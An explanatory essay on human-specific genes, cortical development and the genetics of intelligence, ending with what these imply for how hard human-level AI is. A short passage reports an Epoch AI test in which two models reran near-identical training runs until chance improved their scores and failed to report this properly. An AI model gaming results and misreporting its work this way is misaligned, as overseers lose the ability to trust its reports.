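*Human-Specific Genes, Cortical Progenitor Cells, and Microcephaly* reports that high doses of the human-specific gene ARHGAP11B in mouse embryos produced more basal progenitors and, in half the cases, folds in the normally smooth cortex. In ferrets, the gene led to more basal radial glia, a longer period of neuron production and more neurons in the upper layers of the cortex, according to *Human-specific ARHGAP11B induces hallmarks of neocortical expansion in developing ferret neocortex* (Kalebic, Gilardi and colleagues, 2018).

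*Human-specific ARHGAP11B increases size and folding of primate neocortex* (2020) describes a more natural test in marmosets, small monkeys with a nearly smooth cortex. Heide, Haffner and colleagues gave marmoset embryos ARHGAP11B with its own human promoter, so the fetuses made about as much of the protein as human fetuses do. At 101 days of pregnancy, their cortex was larger than normal, had begun to fold, and contained more basal radial glia and upper-layer neurons.

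The researchers ended the experiment before birth, partly because they couldn't predict how the gene would affect the monkeys' behaviour and welfare. It therefore shows that ARHGAP11B can enlarge a primate's cortex, but not that it makes a monkey more intelligent. The closest evidence comes from mice bred with the gene. *Human‐specific ARHGAP11B ensures human‐like basal progenitor levels in hominid cerebral organoids* reports that these mice kept a larger cortex into adulthood and did better on cognitive tests.

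NOTCH2NL proteins strengthen Notch signalling, which progenitors use to delay turning into neurons. Humans have three working NOTCH2NL genes, while other apes have only a non-functional version. Extra NOTCH2NL increases the number of progenitors in mice, and human organoids without two of the genes form neurons too early (*Unraveling mechanisms of human brain evolution*).

Seventy-two percent of people who lack the stretch of chromosome 1 containing the NOTCH2NL genes have an unusually small head, and 42 percent of people with an extra copy have an unusually large one. This fits the experiments, but the same stretch contains other genes that may affect the number of progenitors, so we can't attribute the whole effect to NOTCH2NL.

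TKTL1 is more controversial. In 2022, Anneline Pinson and colleagues reported that one amino acid in this protein differs between Neanderthals and nearly all living people. The modern version increased the number of basal radial glia in mouse and ferret embryos, and putting the older version into human organoids reduced it. Critics replied in *Science* that some living people carry the older version, with no known effect on their brains. Pinson and colleagues answered that such people are very rare. Even if the modern version adds neurons, it can't explain the main increase in human brain size, because Neanderthals had brains about as large as ours.

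### A broken copy that slows synapses down

The gene SRGAP2 helps synapses mature. A duplication copied only the first 9 of its 22 coding segments, and a second duplication later copied that copy. *Complex intrachromosomal rearrangement in 1q leading to 1q32.2 microdeletion* dates these duplications to about 3.4 and 2.4 million years ago. The second copy, SRGAP2C, makes a shortened protein that attaches to the original protein and blocks it, so an incomplete copy of the gene was enough to slow synapse maturation.

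In 2012, Cécile Charrier, Franck Polleux and colleagues showed that SRGAP2C makes mouse neurons grow more dendritic spines, which then mature more slowly. Barker (2025) explains how in *Protein tug-of-war controls pace of synaptic development, sets human brains apart*. SRGAP2 speeds up the maturation of synapses and another protein, SYNGAP, slows it, and each reduces the amount of the other. In most mammals the two are roughly balanced. In humans, SRGAP2C and its sister copy SRGAP2B suppress SRGAP2, so SYNGAP builds up at the synapse.

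Baptiste Libé-Philippot and colleagues tested this in 2024 by switching off both human copies in human neurons and transplanting the neurons into mice. After 18 months, the synapses resembled those of children aged five to ten, according to flanders.bio's *Scientists discover unexpected link between genes involved in human brain evolution*. In a related experiment, transplanted human neurons without SYNGAP began responding three months earlier than usual to what the mouse saw. The change in pace therefore affects how circuits work as well as how synapses look.

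It is harder to establish whether the slower pace improves learning. Ewoud Schmidt and colleagues reported in 2021 that mice with SRGAP2C had more connections within the cortex and were better at distinguishing textures with their whiskers. But the gene also slowed the maturation of those connections, so either change could explain the improvement. Experiments that remove SYNGAP have a similar problem. Gavin Rumbaugh, a neuroscientist who studies SYNGAP, told Barker that its large effect on dendrite branching probably matters more for circuits than its effect on timing.

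SRGAP2C may also affect the layout of the brain. Monkeys with the gene had slower synapse development, but also more cells in one layer of the visual cortex and more flexible hands, according to *Brain developmental and cortical connectivity changes in transgenic monkeys*.

More SYNGAP might even affect a learning rule, by making synapses harder to strengthen at any age. SYNGAP limits how many receptors a neuron inserts at a synapse (*Molecular mechanisms of synaptogenesis*), and inserting receptors is one way mature synapses strengthen during learning. The experiments on transplanted neurons measured growth and activity, so they don't show whether more SYNGAP has this effect.

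### The same cells with different gene activity

If the human cortex had a new design, we might expect it to contain new kinds of cells. Jorstad, Song and colleagues (*Comparative transcriptomics reveals human-specific cortical features*, 2023) looked for such cells in more than 570,000 nuclei from the middle temporal gyrus of humans, chimpanzees, gorillas, macaques and marmosets. People use this area to understand language.

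The researchers found 57 cell types that all five species share. The great apes, including humans, have each type in nearly the same proportions and layers. A finer division gave 151 types in humans and 109 in chimpanzees, but the human samples included extra tissue from one layer, which could account for the difference.

Gene activity has changed more than the cells themselves. In any one cell type, between 1 and 8 percent of active genes were active at a level found only in humans, typically about four times higher or lower than in the other species. Chimpanzee neurons were more like gorilla neurons than like human neurons, even though chimpanzees are more closely related to us than to gorillas, so human neurons must have changed unusually fast. Many of the affected genes help synapses form or carry signals.

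Jorstad and colleagues conclude that only a few hundred genes have a distinctively human pattern. Another analysis, described by the engineering society IEEE EMBS, found recently evolved differences in 24 percent of the genes it examined in the same area. The total evidently depends a lot on the method. Neither analysis found a new kind of neuron.

The comparison counts against a radical redesign of the adult cortex. But the same cells could connect in different ways, and adult tissue can't show which genes were active while the brain was growing. *Differences and similarities between human and chimpanzee neural progenitors* partly fills that gap with younger cells from organoids. Gene activity in these cells differed most between progenitors and neurons, and second most between the two species.

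### Small edits to regulatory DNA

Some of the changes in gene activity probably come from human accelerated regions, which are stretches of DNA that stayed almost the same in other mammals for tens of millions of years but changed quickly on the human line. One of them, HARE5, raises the activity of the gene FZD8, which affects how fast progenitors divide. The human and chimpanzee versions of HARE5 differ at only 16 bases.

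In 2015, Lomax Boyd, Debra Silver and colleagues attached the human and chimpanzee versions of the enhancer to the gene FZD8 and put each into mice. The human version became active earlier and more strongly, and the progenitors divided faster. By late in fetal development, mice with the human version had brains about 12 percent larger than mice with the chimpanzee version.

Another accelerated region, near the gene PTPRG, may change how one type of neuron connects. PTPRG encodes a protein that helps organise new synapses. A single changed base in the region removes a site where a regulatory protein could attach, and the human version is less active than the chimpanzee version in cultured cells. Jorstad and colleagues found lower PTPRG activity in a few human cell types, including one type of deep-layer neuron that makes a lot of this regulatory protein. The link is plausible, but nobody has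 tested it by putting the human base into an animal and examining its synapses.

In a given cell type, 15 to 40 percent of the genes with human-specific activity lie near an accelerated region or a stretch of DNA that humans have lost. Being near a gene doesn't prove that a region controls it. The researchers linked 92 of these genes to particular accelerated regions by combining their results with maps of how DNA folds inside neurons.

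### Speech, habits and mouse calls

In 2001, researchers traced a severe inherited speech disorder in a British family to a mutation in the gene FOXP2. The normal human FOXP2 protein differs from the chimpanzee one by two amino acids. In 2002, Wolfgang Enard and colleagues reported that the DNA around the gene varied unusually little among living people. They took this as a sign that a useful version of the gene had spread through the whole population within the past 200,000 years, an event called a selective sweep.

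In 2018, Elizabeth Atkinson and colleagues examined a larger and more diverse set of genomes and found no evidence of the sweep. The earlier result seems to have come from its small, uneven sample of people. This undermines the popular story that FOXP2 recently gave modern humans speech, but it doesn't show that the two amino acid changes are unimportant. Neanderthals had them too, so they must be older than the supposed sweep.

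When Enard and colleagues gave mice the two human amino acids in FOXP2, neurons in the striatum grew longer dendrites, and their synapses weakened more after stimulation that normally weakens them. In a later maze experiment, mice with these changes formed habits faster than ordinary mice. Of the well-known cases, this comes closest to a change in a learning rule, but it looks like an adjustment to an existing rule, similar to raising the learning rate for decreases in a weight.

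NOVA1 makes a protein that controls how neurons edit RNA. Nearly all living people have a version that differs by one amino acid from the version in Neanderthals and other mammals. In 2025, Yoko Tajima, Robert Darnell and colleagues put the human version into mice, which changed the cries of pups and the courtship calls of adult males. That connects the gene to vocal behaviour, but mice learn little if anything about their calls from one another, so the experiment can't show whether NOVA1 helps people learn to speak.

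### Sorting the cases

Most of the changes fit more of the same tissue or timing:

| Change | Type | Main effect | Best fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARHGAP11B | Duplicated gene | More progenitors and neurons | More of the same tissue |
| NOTCH2NL | Duplicated gene | Progenitors multiply for longer | More of the same tissue |
| TKTL1 (disputed) | Altered protein | More progenitors | More of the same tissue |
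| HARE5 | Regulatory DNA | Progenitors divide faster | More of the same tissue |
| SRGAP2C | Duplicated gene | More synapses, slower maturation | Timing, with some architecture |
| Region near PTPRG | Regulatory DNA | Less of a synapse-building protein in one cell type | Architecture, untested |
| FOXP2 | Altered protein | Stronger weakening of synapses in the striatum | Learning rule, perhaps |
| NOVA1 | Altered protein | Different calls in mice | Unclear |

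None of these changes is known to act mainly on a drive or a circuit in the hypothalamus. Two others come closer, but neither is a good example. In one, a rare type of inhibitory neuron in the human cortex makes an enzyme needed to produce dopamine, while the same type of neuron in chimpanzees and gorillas does not. Macaques and marmosets have the enzyme in these cells, though, so it isn't unique to humans. The cortex also gets most of its dopamine from deeper brain regions.

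The other case is a stretch of regulatory DNA near the gene for the androgen receptor, which responds to male hormones. Cory McLean and colleagues reported in 2011 that humans have lost this stretch. In other mammals, it helps to produce sensory whiskers and small spines on the penis. Losing these structures must change what an animal feels, possibly during mating too, but nobody has shown that the DNA loss changed a reward circuit in the brain.

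### What the experiments could miss

Researchers would probably have found this pattern even if many human drives had changed. They have mostly studied the cortex, because it is much larger in humans. Injections into the embryonic brain usually target it, most organoids imitate it, and the large comparison of ape cells sampled only one part of it. A larger or folded cortex is also easy to see, but a stronger wish for approval would be hard to recognise in a mouse.

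Changes to drives could be very small. If a gene is equally active in every cell of a tissue, and its activity then doubles in a cell type that makes up one cell in a thousand, the tissue average rises by only 0.1 percent, which older methods would miss. Measuring gene activity in each cell separately solves this problem, but only if researchers sample the right region in both humans and apes.

The well-studied changes are also a tiny share of the possible ones. Humans and chimpanzees differ at about 35 million single bases. If half of those changes happened on the human line and 8.2 percent of that half fell in DNA that selection protects, there would be about 1.4 million to examine. The real number is lower, because selection removes many changes in such DNA, but it is still far larger than the handful researchers have tested in animals.

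Even among duplicated genes, most candidates have yet to be tested. *Human-specific gene expansions contribute to brain evolution*, a 2025 survey, used a complete human genome to identify 213 gene families specific to humans. In those families, 362 gene copies were present in every person tested and active in the brain. The team then tested a few of them in zebrafish. GPR89B made the brain slightly larger, and FRMPD2B changed signalling at synapses (UC Davis Genome Center's *Finding Human Brain Genes in Duplicated DNA*). These results extend the familiar pattern.

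Many duplicated genes may do little. A wider survey, *Influence of cis-regulatory elements on expression divergence in human segmental duplications* (2026), examined 605 duplicated gene families and found that human-specific copies tend to be less active than the originals. The researchers also tested thousands of short pieces of regulatory DNA from 26 of these families. In cells derived from a nerve tumour, 34 percent of comparisons between a new copy and its original showed a difference, but the median difference was only 1.13-fold. DNA outside the duplicated stretches seemed to have more influence, so a copy's activity may depend largely on where in the genome it landed.

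Having many copies of a gene doesn't prove that it is important either. Researchers have also linked the TBC1D3 gene family to the growth of the frontal cortex, yet people differ by as many as 20 copies of it. *Independent expansion, selection, and hypervariability of the TBC1D3 gene family in humans* offers the explanation that only some of the copies are active.

Bias can't account for everything. The human cortex is much larger than a chimpanzee's, and human synapses mature slowly, so the genome must contain changes that produce these differences. But the bias limits how confidently we can say that changes to rewards or learning rules are rare.

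Even a complete list of the genes that enlarged the cortex wouldn't explain why a larger one was worth having. Neurons use a lot of energy, so extra ones must bring enough benefit to make up for it. In Patel, Marblestone leans towards the view that much of the cortex's potential was already there, and that what changed was the incentive to expand it and connect it to social instincts. A child who wants to watch and listen to its elders can learn how to make a spear without inventing one, so a small change in what children enjoy could have made extra cortex much more useful. The known genes are compatible with this view, but so far none provides evidence for the change in rewards that it requires.

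## What do genetic differences in intelligence reveal about the design?

Researchers also look for genes that affect cognition by comparing living people. Using data from millions of volunteers, they have linked thousands of genetic variants to differences in test scores and education. But this method can detect a gene only if people have different versions of it. ARHGAP11B, for example, seems to have helped enlarge the human cortex, but if everyone has the same version, it can't explain why one person scores higher than another.

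### What the methods measure

Heritability is the share of the variation in a trait, within one population, that goes with genetic differences:

heritability = genetic variance / total variance

IQ scores have a standard deviation (a typical distance from the average) of 15 points, so their variance is 15², or 225. If heritability is one-third, genetic differences account for 75 of that. In a population of clones living in the same range of environments, heritability would be zero, much as it is for the number of legs people have, and the variance would fall to 150, which is a standard deviation of about 12.

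Researchers use genome-wide association studies to search for the variants behind heritability. At each of several million positions in the genome, they test whether people with more copies of one version tend to score higher. Because they run so many tests, they accept a result only if chance would produce it less than once in 20 million tries. Even then, the cause may be a neighbouring variant, because people usually inherit neighbouring variants together.

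A polygenic score combines the results into one number for each person:

score = sum of (copies of each variant × its estimated effect)

*Beyond Mendel* (2026) explains that experiments that disable a gene can show whether a trait depends on it, while association studies trace the natural genetic variation that makes individuals differ.

### Thousands of small effects

Researchers first tested individual genes that seemed likely to matter for intelligence. According to *Genetic variation, brain, and intelligence differences*, this approach produced no replicable results, with the partial exception of a version of the gene APOE that accounts for about 1 percent of the variation among older people.

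Studies with much larger samples were more successful. Savage, Jansen and Stringer (2018), in *Genome-wide association meta-analysis in 269,867 individuals*, combined data from 14 groups of people of European ancestry who had taken various cognitive tests. They found 205 regions of the genome linked to intelligence. In new samples, their polygenic score explained at most 5.2 percent of the variance. Knowing someone's polygenic score would reduce the uncertainty about their IQ only from a standard deviation of 15 points to 14.6.

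*Polygenic prediction of educational attainment within and between families* (Okbay, Wu and colleagues, 2022) studied 3 million people and found 3,952 variants associated with years of schooling. Each extra copy of a typical variant went with 1.4 more weeks of schooling. The polygenic score explained 12 to 16 percent of the variance in schooling. In one American sample, 7 percent of people in the lowest tenth of scores had a college degree, compared with 71 percent in the highest tenth.

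But schooling also depends on money, health and persistence, and some of the score's predictive power has nothing to do with how a person's brain grows. Among Americans of African ancestry, the score explained only 1.3 to 2.3 percent of the variance in schooling. Such scores don't transfer reliably between populations, so they can't be used to compare one population with another.

Family background is another complication, because parents who pass on variants linked to education may also provide books and quiet places to study. Comparing siblings helps separate genetic effects from family background, because each child inherits a random selection of each parent's variants. Okbay and colleagues used about 53,000 people with genetic data from siblings and 3,500 with data from both parents. Once they accounted for the parents' scores, the link between the education score and schooling fell by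 44 percent, and the link between a separate score based on cognitive tests and test performance fell by 18 percent. *Comparing Within- and Between-Family Polygenic Score Prediction* found a much larger drop for IQ, 48 percent within families, compared with 12 percent for height. The size of the effect is uncertain, but ordinary polygenic scores clearly reflect more than the effects of a person's own genes.

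### How much variation is genetic?

Common variants accounted for 19 percent of the variation in intelligence in the study by Savage and colleagues, much less than most family studies had suggested. *Estimation and mapping of the missing heritability of human phenotypes* (Wainschtein, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) looked for the rest in the complete genomes of 347,630 people from UK Biobank, a large British health database. The analysis included variants as rare as one copy in 10,000.

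| | Reasoning test | Education |
|---|---|---|
| Heritability from complete genomes | 33% | 35% |
| Heritability from comparing relatives | 41% | 41% |

Rare variants accounted for about 43 percent of the genome-based heritability estimate for education, the largest share among the 34 traits in the study. The estimates for both education and reasoning were significantly higher before Wainschtein and colleagues corrected for where people were born. Ancestry and living conditions both vary from place to place in Britain, so variants can be correlated with better test results without causing them. The reasoning test gives people two minutes to answer 13 questions, and such a noisy measure tends to make heritability look lower than it is.

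According to *The missing heritability question is now (mostly) answered*, two other methods that try to exclude the family environment also give an average heritability of about 30 percent across many traits. The essay *The Good News Is That One Side Has Definitively Won* says that both sides of the old argument over heritability think the new genome data have settled it, but they disagree on how. Heritability measures only the differences between people, so who is right matters little for understanding the design that human brains share.

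### When a gene breaks

Rare mutations can have much larger effects. In *The impact of rare protein coding genetic variation on adult cognitive function* (2023), Chen, Tian and colleagues searched the protein-coding DNA of more than 450,000 UK Biobank participants for variants that cut a protein short. They found eight genes in which such variants were associated with less schooling, slower reactions or lower reasoning scores.

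One of the eight, KDM5B, codes for an enzyme that changes how DNA is packaged and so affects the activity of other genes. About one participant in 1,900 had a damaged copy, and these people averaged 1.5 fewer years of schooling, more than 50 times the effect of a typical common variant. Mice with one damaged copy had worse memory than normal mice, and mice with two had even worse memory. The mutation also changed the animals' skeletons, and human carriers differed from other people in grip strength and bone density. Damage to a gene with such general effects can lower test scores even if the gene contains no instructions specific to thinking.

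KDM5B is more active in the brain before birth than in adulthood, so some of the harm probably happens early. Wellcome Sanger Institute's *Links between genetics and cognition change across childhood* describes a 2026 study of 6,495 British children in which the link between rare variants and IQ was strongest at age 4 and had weakened by 16, while the link with common variants grew. Perhaps the rare variants delay development and some children partly catch up. But only about 1,000 children took the test at age 4, and tests for such different ages can't measure exactly the same abilities.

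### Which genes and cells stand out?

Savage and colleagues compared their results with lists of the genes used by different tissues and cell types to find out where the linked genes act. Among tissues, the signal was particularly strong in the frontal cortex. Among cell types, it was strongest in medium spiny neurons, the main neurons of the striatum, followed by pyramidal neurons in the hippocampus and in a part of the cortex that processes touch.

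Many cell types use the same genes, so a signal in one can appear in another. After accounting for this overlap, Savage and colleagues found separate signals in medium spiny neurons, pyramidal neurons of the hippocampus, and neuroblasts, which are immature neurons. The linked genes often help produce neurons, guide the development of the nervous system, or regulate synapses. Chen and colleagues found similar groups of genes when they studied rare variants.

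The evidence on the brain's supporting cells is less consistent. *A combined analysis of genetically correlated traits identifies 187 loci* links intelligence to myelination, in which some of these cells insulate axons. However, Okbay and colleagues found a weaker signal for education in supporting cells than in neurons.

Savage and colleagues don't single out the hypothalamus, though association studies can detect its influence on other traits. In 2015, Adam Locke and colleagues found that genes linked to body mass index were especially active there and in some other parts of the brain. So differences in test scores probably depend more on the striatum, hippocampus and cortex than on the hypothalamus. But this is poor evidence that innate rewards aren't a large part of the design, because association studies, like twin studies, can't detect drives that are the same in everyone. Medium spiny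 neurons also receive dopamine and learn from rewards, so a variant that affects them could change either how fast people learn or what they find worth learning.

### Why complicated machinery has to be shared

The evolutionary psychologists Tooby and Cosmides argue in *On the Universality of Human Nature and the Uniqueness of the Individual* (1990) that the design itself should be nearly the same in everyone. A complicated mechanism needs many genes that work together. Sexual reproduction shuffles the parents' genes in every generation, so a mechanism can't persist if it depends on a large set of variants that only some people have.

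Suppose a mechanism works only in people who have all of 20 independent variants, and each variant is equally common:

| Share of people with each variant | Share with all 20 |
|---|---|
| 50% | about 1 in a million |
| 90% | 12% |
| 99% | 82% |
| 99.9% | 98% |

If someone with one copy of each of the 20 genes had a child with a partner who had none, the child would again have about a one-in-a-million chance of inheriting all 20. So natural selection can build the mechanism only gradually, with each new part spreading after the parts it depends on are common. The odds would be better if the 20 genes were next to one another on a chromosome and were inherited together, but Tooby and Cosmides argue that human genes don't form such large, coordinated groups.

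One exception is a single gene that acts as a switch between two complicated designs, as one on the Y chromosome does for sex. Both sexes have nearly all the genes for building male and female bodies, so the switch doesn't need to contain either design. Another exception is a single variant that is useful by itself, like the one that lets many adults digest milk.

Most other inherited differences should therefore be adjustments to shared machinery, or minor faults in it. Tooby and Cosmides give the example of a mechanism for aggression that everyone has, but that has a "shorter fuse" in some people. They compare the effects of genetic variation to 10,000 microscopic injuries scattered at random through otherwise identical brains, with a few larger ones added.

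Defence against parasites may maintain much of the genetic variation in intelligence. Parasites adapt to the proteins most common among their hosts, so a rare version of a protein can protect someone from infection. Any effect of that version on the mind would be a side effect.

Tooby and Cosmides' argument doesn't limit how large the differences can be, because many small adjustments can add up, as they do for height. It also doesn't show what the shared machinery contains. They believe the mind has many specialised "mental organs", but genetic shuffling would just as effectively prevent people from inheriting different general-purpose learning algorithms.

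### Damage, settings or a detour through the environment

One explanation for the thousands of small effects is that everyone has a slightly different collection of harmful mutations. Selection keeps removing them while new ones appear. The essay *Is missing heritability actually missing?* describes the balance between the two, which roughly gives:

frequency = mutation rate / loss of fitness per copy

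If a particular mutation arises once in 100 million copies of the genome and reduces the number of surviving offspring by 1 percent, its expected frequency is one in a million. If it reduces the number by only 0.001 percent, its expected frequency is one in a thousand.

This explanation works well for the genes that Chen and colleagues found. Fenner, Holmans and colleagues (2026), in *Analysis of rare coding variants in schizophrenia-associated genes and generalised cognition*, also reported that among 76,783 people without schizophrenia, rare damaging variants in genes that tolerate little damage were associated with lower cognitive scores. But the explanation doesn't work as well for variants that a third of people's chromosomes carry, and Savage and colleagues found that such common variants account for more than their share of heritability.

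Common variants may instead adjust settings, such as the number of neurons or how readily synapses change. Jansen, Nagel and colleagues (2020), in *Genome-wide meta-analysis of brain volume identifies genomic loci and genes*, found that brain volume and intelligence share some genetic influences. *Mendelian randomization suggests that head circumference, but not birth weight and length* reports that variants linked to a larger head tend to be associated with higher intelligence, while variants linked to greater birth weight or length do not. This makes general body growth an unlikely explanation for the association, though the same variants could affect the brain in ways unrelated to its size.

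Third, the effects may pass through personality and surroundings. Suppose a variant makes reading slightly more enjoyable, and a child who has it reads for ten extra minutes a day, which adds up to about 600 hours of practice over ten years. The effect would show up even between siblings, because it starts with the child's own DNA. In a home without books, the same variant might do nothing. Children choose more of how they spend their time as they get older, which could explain why the link between common variants and intelligence grows with age. But variants that affect late-maturing parts of the brain could produce the same trend.

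Several kinds of evidence could help to separate these explanations:

| Evidence | Slight damage | Different settings | Indirect effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newer version of a variant | Usually lowers scores | Raises or lowers them | No clear pattern |
| People with extreme combinations | Less damage is always better | Either extreme may be a disadvantage | Depends on surroundings |
| Same variant in very different homes and schools | Similar effect | Similar effect | Different effect |

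One of the strongest results from Savage and colleagues, a variant of SLC39A8, fits the first column. The gene helps move metals into cells, and the newer version of the variant changes the protein and is associated with lower scores. A single variant can't establish the general pattern, however, and the explanations don't exclude one another. Damage best explains most of the rare variants with large effects, while any mixture of the three explanations could account for the common ones.

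We can't learn much from how the variants' effects combine. In 2.6 million people, Okbay and colleagues found no common variant for which two copies had clearly more or less than twice the effect of one. Chen and colleagues found that the effects of rare and common variants also add up. We would expect this whether the variants slightly change settings or cause minor damage. A more direct test would be to edit a variant into human neurons and measure whether their synapses change differently. That will be difficult for variants that change a person's total schooling by only about a week and a half.

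### Many genes, perhaps a short algorithm

A trait can depend on thousands of genetic variants even if the algorithm behind it is simple. Suppose 10,000 laptops sort a list using the same ten-line program. Their speeds will depend on the processor, memory, cooling and battery, and on thousands of tiny manufacturing differences. A statistician could add up the effects of those differences to predict a laptop's speed, much as a polygenic score adds up the effects of genetic variants to predict a test result.

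The learning rule that evolved in Chalmers' simulation is encoded in only 35 bits. Real neurons need receptors, ion pumps, a supply of energy and insulated axons to carry out even a rule that simple. A variant in any of the genes involved could make learning slightly faster or slower without changing the rule.

The known variants also contain very little information. A person can have zero, one or two copies of each, which takes about 1.6 bits (log₂ 3) to record. All 3,952 variants linked to education therefore take up less than 800 bytes per person. That is enough to adjust many settings, but it doesn't measure how much information the underlying design contains.

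These variants also cannot show whether the design consists mainly of learning rules, architecture, rewards or timing. A gene that affects synapses could change the speed of a learning rule, and one that affects the birth of neurons could change a region's size or the age at which it matures. The brain's algorithm could still be complicated, but evidence for that would have to come mostly from the DNA that people share.

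## What does each answer imply about how hard human-level AI is?

The genome's specification of the brain probably fits in a few megabytes, but it could still take a long time to find. A single discovery might reveal a learning rule, but hundreds of wiring patterns or rewards would more likely have to be found one at a time, unless developers can replace them with data and computing power.

### One missing algorithm

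If the genome mainly encodes a learning rule, AI developers are missing one compact idea. They could find it by working out what the cortex does, or by searching for it automatically, as Oh and colleagues did with their rule for Atari games. Progress could then be sudden, because the same rule can apply to every connection in a network of any size.

Byrnes expects a jump of this kind. In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), he argues that intelligence has a "simple(ish) core" that language models lack. His evidence is the human brain, whose design fits in a small genome and has changed little since our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees. People have used it to invent farming, science and computers, though it didn't evolve for any of them. The core he describes is more than a rule for synapses, because it includes the layered circuit that the cortex repeats about 100 million times.

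Byrnes guesses that going from the first impressive results to superintelligence, AI much better than people at nearly everything, would take at most 30 person-years of research. *AI 2027*, a forecast in which superintelligence develops from language models, allows millions of person-years for the same step. Byrnes also expects training to need less than a thousandth of the computation used to train GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, which took about 2 × 10^25 operations. Ten H100s, AI chips that can each do about 10^15 operations per second, could do a thousandth of that in about 23 days at full speed. Tens of thousands of groups around the world could afford this.

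Byrnes argues that such a powerful method could exist even though nobody has found it, because valuable ideas can go undiscovered for a long time. His examples include wheeled suitcases, which arrived long after both suitcases and wheels, and the Riemann hypothesis, a mathematical problem that was still unsolved when he wrote despite a million-dollar prize.

A commenter on *Foom & Doom 1* accepts that the core may be simple but doubts that progress would be fast. A 30-page guide could explain how modern language models work, yet building them took many years of research. The commenter expects early versions of any new method to be inefficient and to need huge computing clusters. Those versions could automate much of AI research more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming computer. Developers could also combine the new method with language models, which would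 make the change more gradual.

Byrnes and the commenter also draw different lessons from AlphaZero, which learned chess and Go by playing against itself. Byrnes points out that getting it to the level of a skilled human took a lot of work, but getting it far beyond that level took very little more. The commenter estimates that the second step needs 30 to 300 times as much computation as the first. Both could be right, because Byrnes is counting researchers' time, not computation.

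In 2015, Jacob Cannell made a similar argument about the brain, which he called a universal learning machine. He argued that the genome supplies the machinery for learning and reward, a rough layout and a few simple circuits, and that experience supplies nearly everything else. But he thought deep learning, the training of many-layered networks, was already a method of this kind. If he was right, the sudden discovery has already happened, and the remaining work is mostly scaling and training. A compact learning rule in the genome is therefore compatible with both forecasts.

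Even the right learning rule would need experience to learn from. Another reader told Byrnes that a human brain is useless without 5 to 15 years of training, much of it with the active help of adults, and that no brilliant person has grown up without others to imitate. Byrnes replied that children create a grammatical language if nobody around them has one, as deaf children in Nicaragua did. This is good evidence that people can do more than imitate, but it doesn't show that a learner can manage without years of rich experience, because those children had one another to communicate with.

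### Can AI find the missing method itself?

Developers might not have to make the discovery themselves. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test by the research group Epoch AI. Two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, each got 3,000 hours of AI chip time to invent a better way of training a language model after its initial training on text. The researchers compared the results with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, a recent human invention in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Neither GPT-5.6 Sol nor Claude Fable 5 had seen this method.

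Sol's method achieved 35 percent of the human method's gain on a generous count, and 15 percent after adjusting for slower training and improvements from lucky reruns. Even this gain seems to have come from older methods available to Sol. Fable 5 made no real improvement. Both models repeated nearly identical training runs until chance produced a better score, and neither reported this properly.

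Newer models that apparently remembered the human method did better but still couldn't match it, so the difficulty is in carrying out research as well as having ideas. This evidence comes from only one target, and Owen and Bye note that progress has been very fast. But a new learning algorithm for general intelligence would be a much larger invention than the one these models failed to match, so inventing it in autumn 2026 would probably still have needed substantial human help.

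### A large box of tools

If the genome mainly specifies architecture, AI developers are missing many separate wiring arrangements that make learning faster. Zador draws this lesson from animals that are competent soon after birth. He thinks AI researchers should look for good wiring, and for compact rules that generate it, instead of relying on ever better learning algorithms.

Convolution is one such arrangement, and extra data and computation can replace it. In 2020, Alexey Dosovitskiy and colleagues at Google trained transformers to recognise images. Transformers have much less built-in structure for images than convolutional networks. They did slightly worse than convolutional networks when trained on about a million pictures, but better when trained on 300 million.

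According to Asterisk, many AI researchers came to expect this result everywhere. The "bitter lesson," as the computer scientist Rich Sutton called it, is that general methods with enormous amounts of data and computing power tend to beat hand-crafted designs. But general methods can replace those designs only when data are plentiful, and it is much easier to collect 300 million photographs than 300 million attempts to repair a car or comfort a child.

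The economist Robin Hanson suggests on his blog, Overcoming Bias, that the brain has even more inherited structure, with an extra-large toolbox of mental modules that can work together in many combinations. He compares it to a single-celled organism that makes far more enzymes than it needs in any one environment. Making the extra enzymes takes a lot of resources but helps the organism adapt. In one computer model, four logic gates were enough for the required tasks, but improvements evolved easily only when there were sixteen.

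If Hanson is right, AI will improve fairly steadily as developers collect tools. Progress could still jump when someone finds an unusually important tool, or when a collection becomes complete enough to do a valuable job.

Hanson points out that people can recover many abilities after brain damage, sometimes even after losing half the brain, and suggests that they find new combinations of the remaining tools. Cannell explains this as relearning, so the recovery doesn't favour either account. The similarity of cell types across the cortex is a problem for Hanson if he means that each cortical tool has its own inherited design. An adult could still have a large toolbox but would have learned most of the tools in it, so AI developers would need a method for making tools rather than the tools themselves.

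### What to reward

Marblestone writes in Asterisk that AI has "substantially mastered" architectures and learning rules but has explored training signals much less. If he is right, developers already have a powerful learning system but lack good signals to train it with. They could look for these in the hypothalamus and brainstem, but Marblestone thinks refining and testing the theory would take very large brain-mapping projects and more than a few years. Searching for rewards in simulation also takes a lot of computation, because a reward's value may become clear only after a simulated lifetime.

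Progress would probably come one reward at a time, though a single reward can make a big difference. Early programs that learned to play Atari games did badly at several of them because a player has to explore for a long time before scoring any points. In 2020, Google DeepMind's Agent57 became the first program to beat a standard human score on all 57 games in a common test. An extra reward for reaching unfamiliar situations was important to its success. A curiosity reward like this needs only a short description, so a genome or a programmer can easily supply it.

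Byrnes argues that general intelligence needs some drives, such as curiosity, but may not need others, such as compassion and the wish for approval. Curiosity is necessary because a learner that starts with no useful knowledge has to seek out experience. Developers could also add drives that no human has, such as a desire to increase a company's bank balance.

If this division is correct, developers could reach human-level ability with only part of the human list. In Byrnes's formula for social reward, another person's pleasure counts in proportion to the importance of the encounter. If a programmer sets that importance to zero, the system can still learn to predict what pleases people, because this helps it sell them things, but their pleasure is no longer a reward in itself. Byrnes therefore expects brain-like AI to be indifferent to human welfare unless someone makes a conceptual breakthrough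 first.

The two groups may be harder to separate than this suggests. Children learn language and many practical skills by paying attention to other people, so an interest in people is part of learning efficiently. An AI could get some of the same information from books and videos without any social drive. Language models get even more this way, since human writing already contains much of what curious people have found out. Asterisk concedes that if language models can reach general intelligence without brain-like learning, Byrnes's model of the brain has little to teach AI safety researchers.

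### Years of experience in the right order

If the genome mainly sets the timing of brain development, AI developers would be short of suitable experience for training their systems. They would need places for an AI to practise, tasks that suit its current abilities and perhaps people for it to interact with. The timetable could be short, but the genome doesn't contain the experience, so its small size doesn't make that experience any easier to supply.

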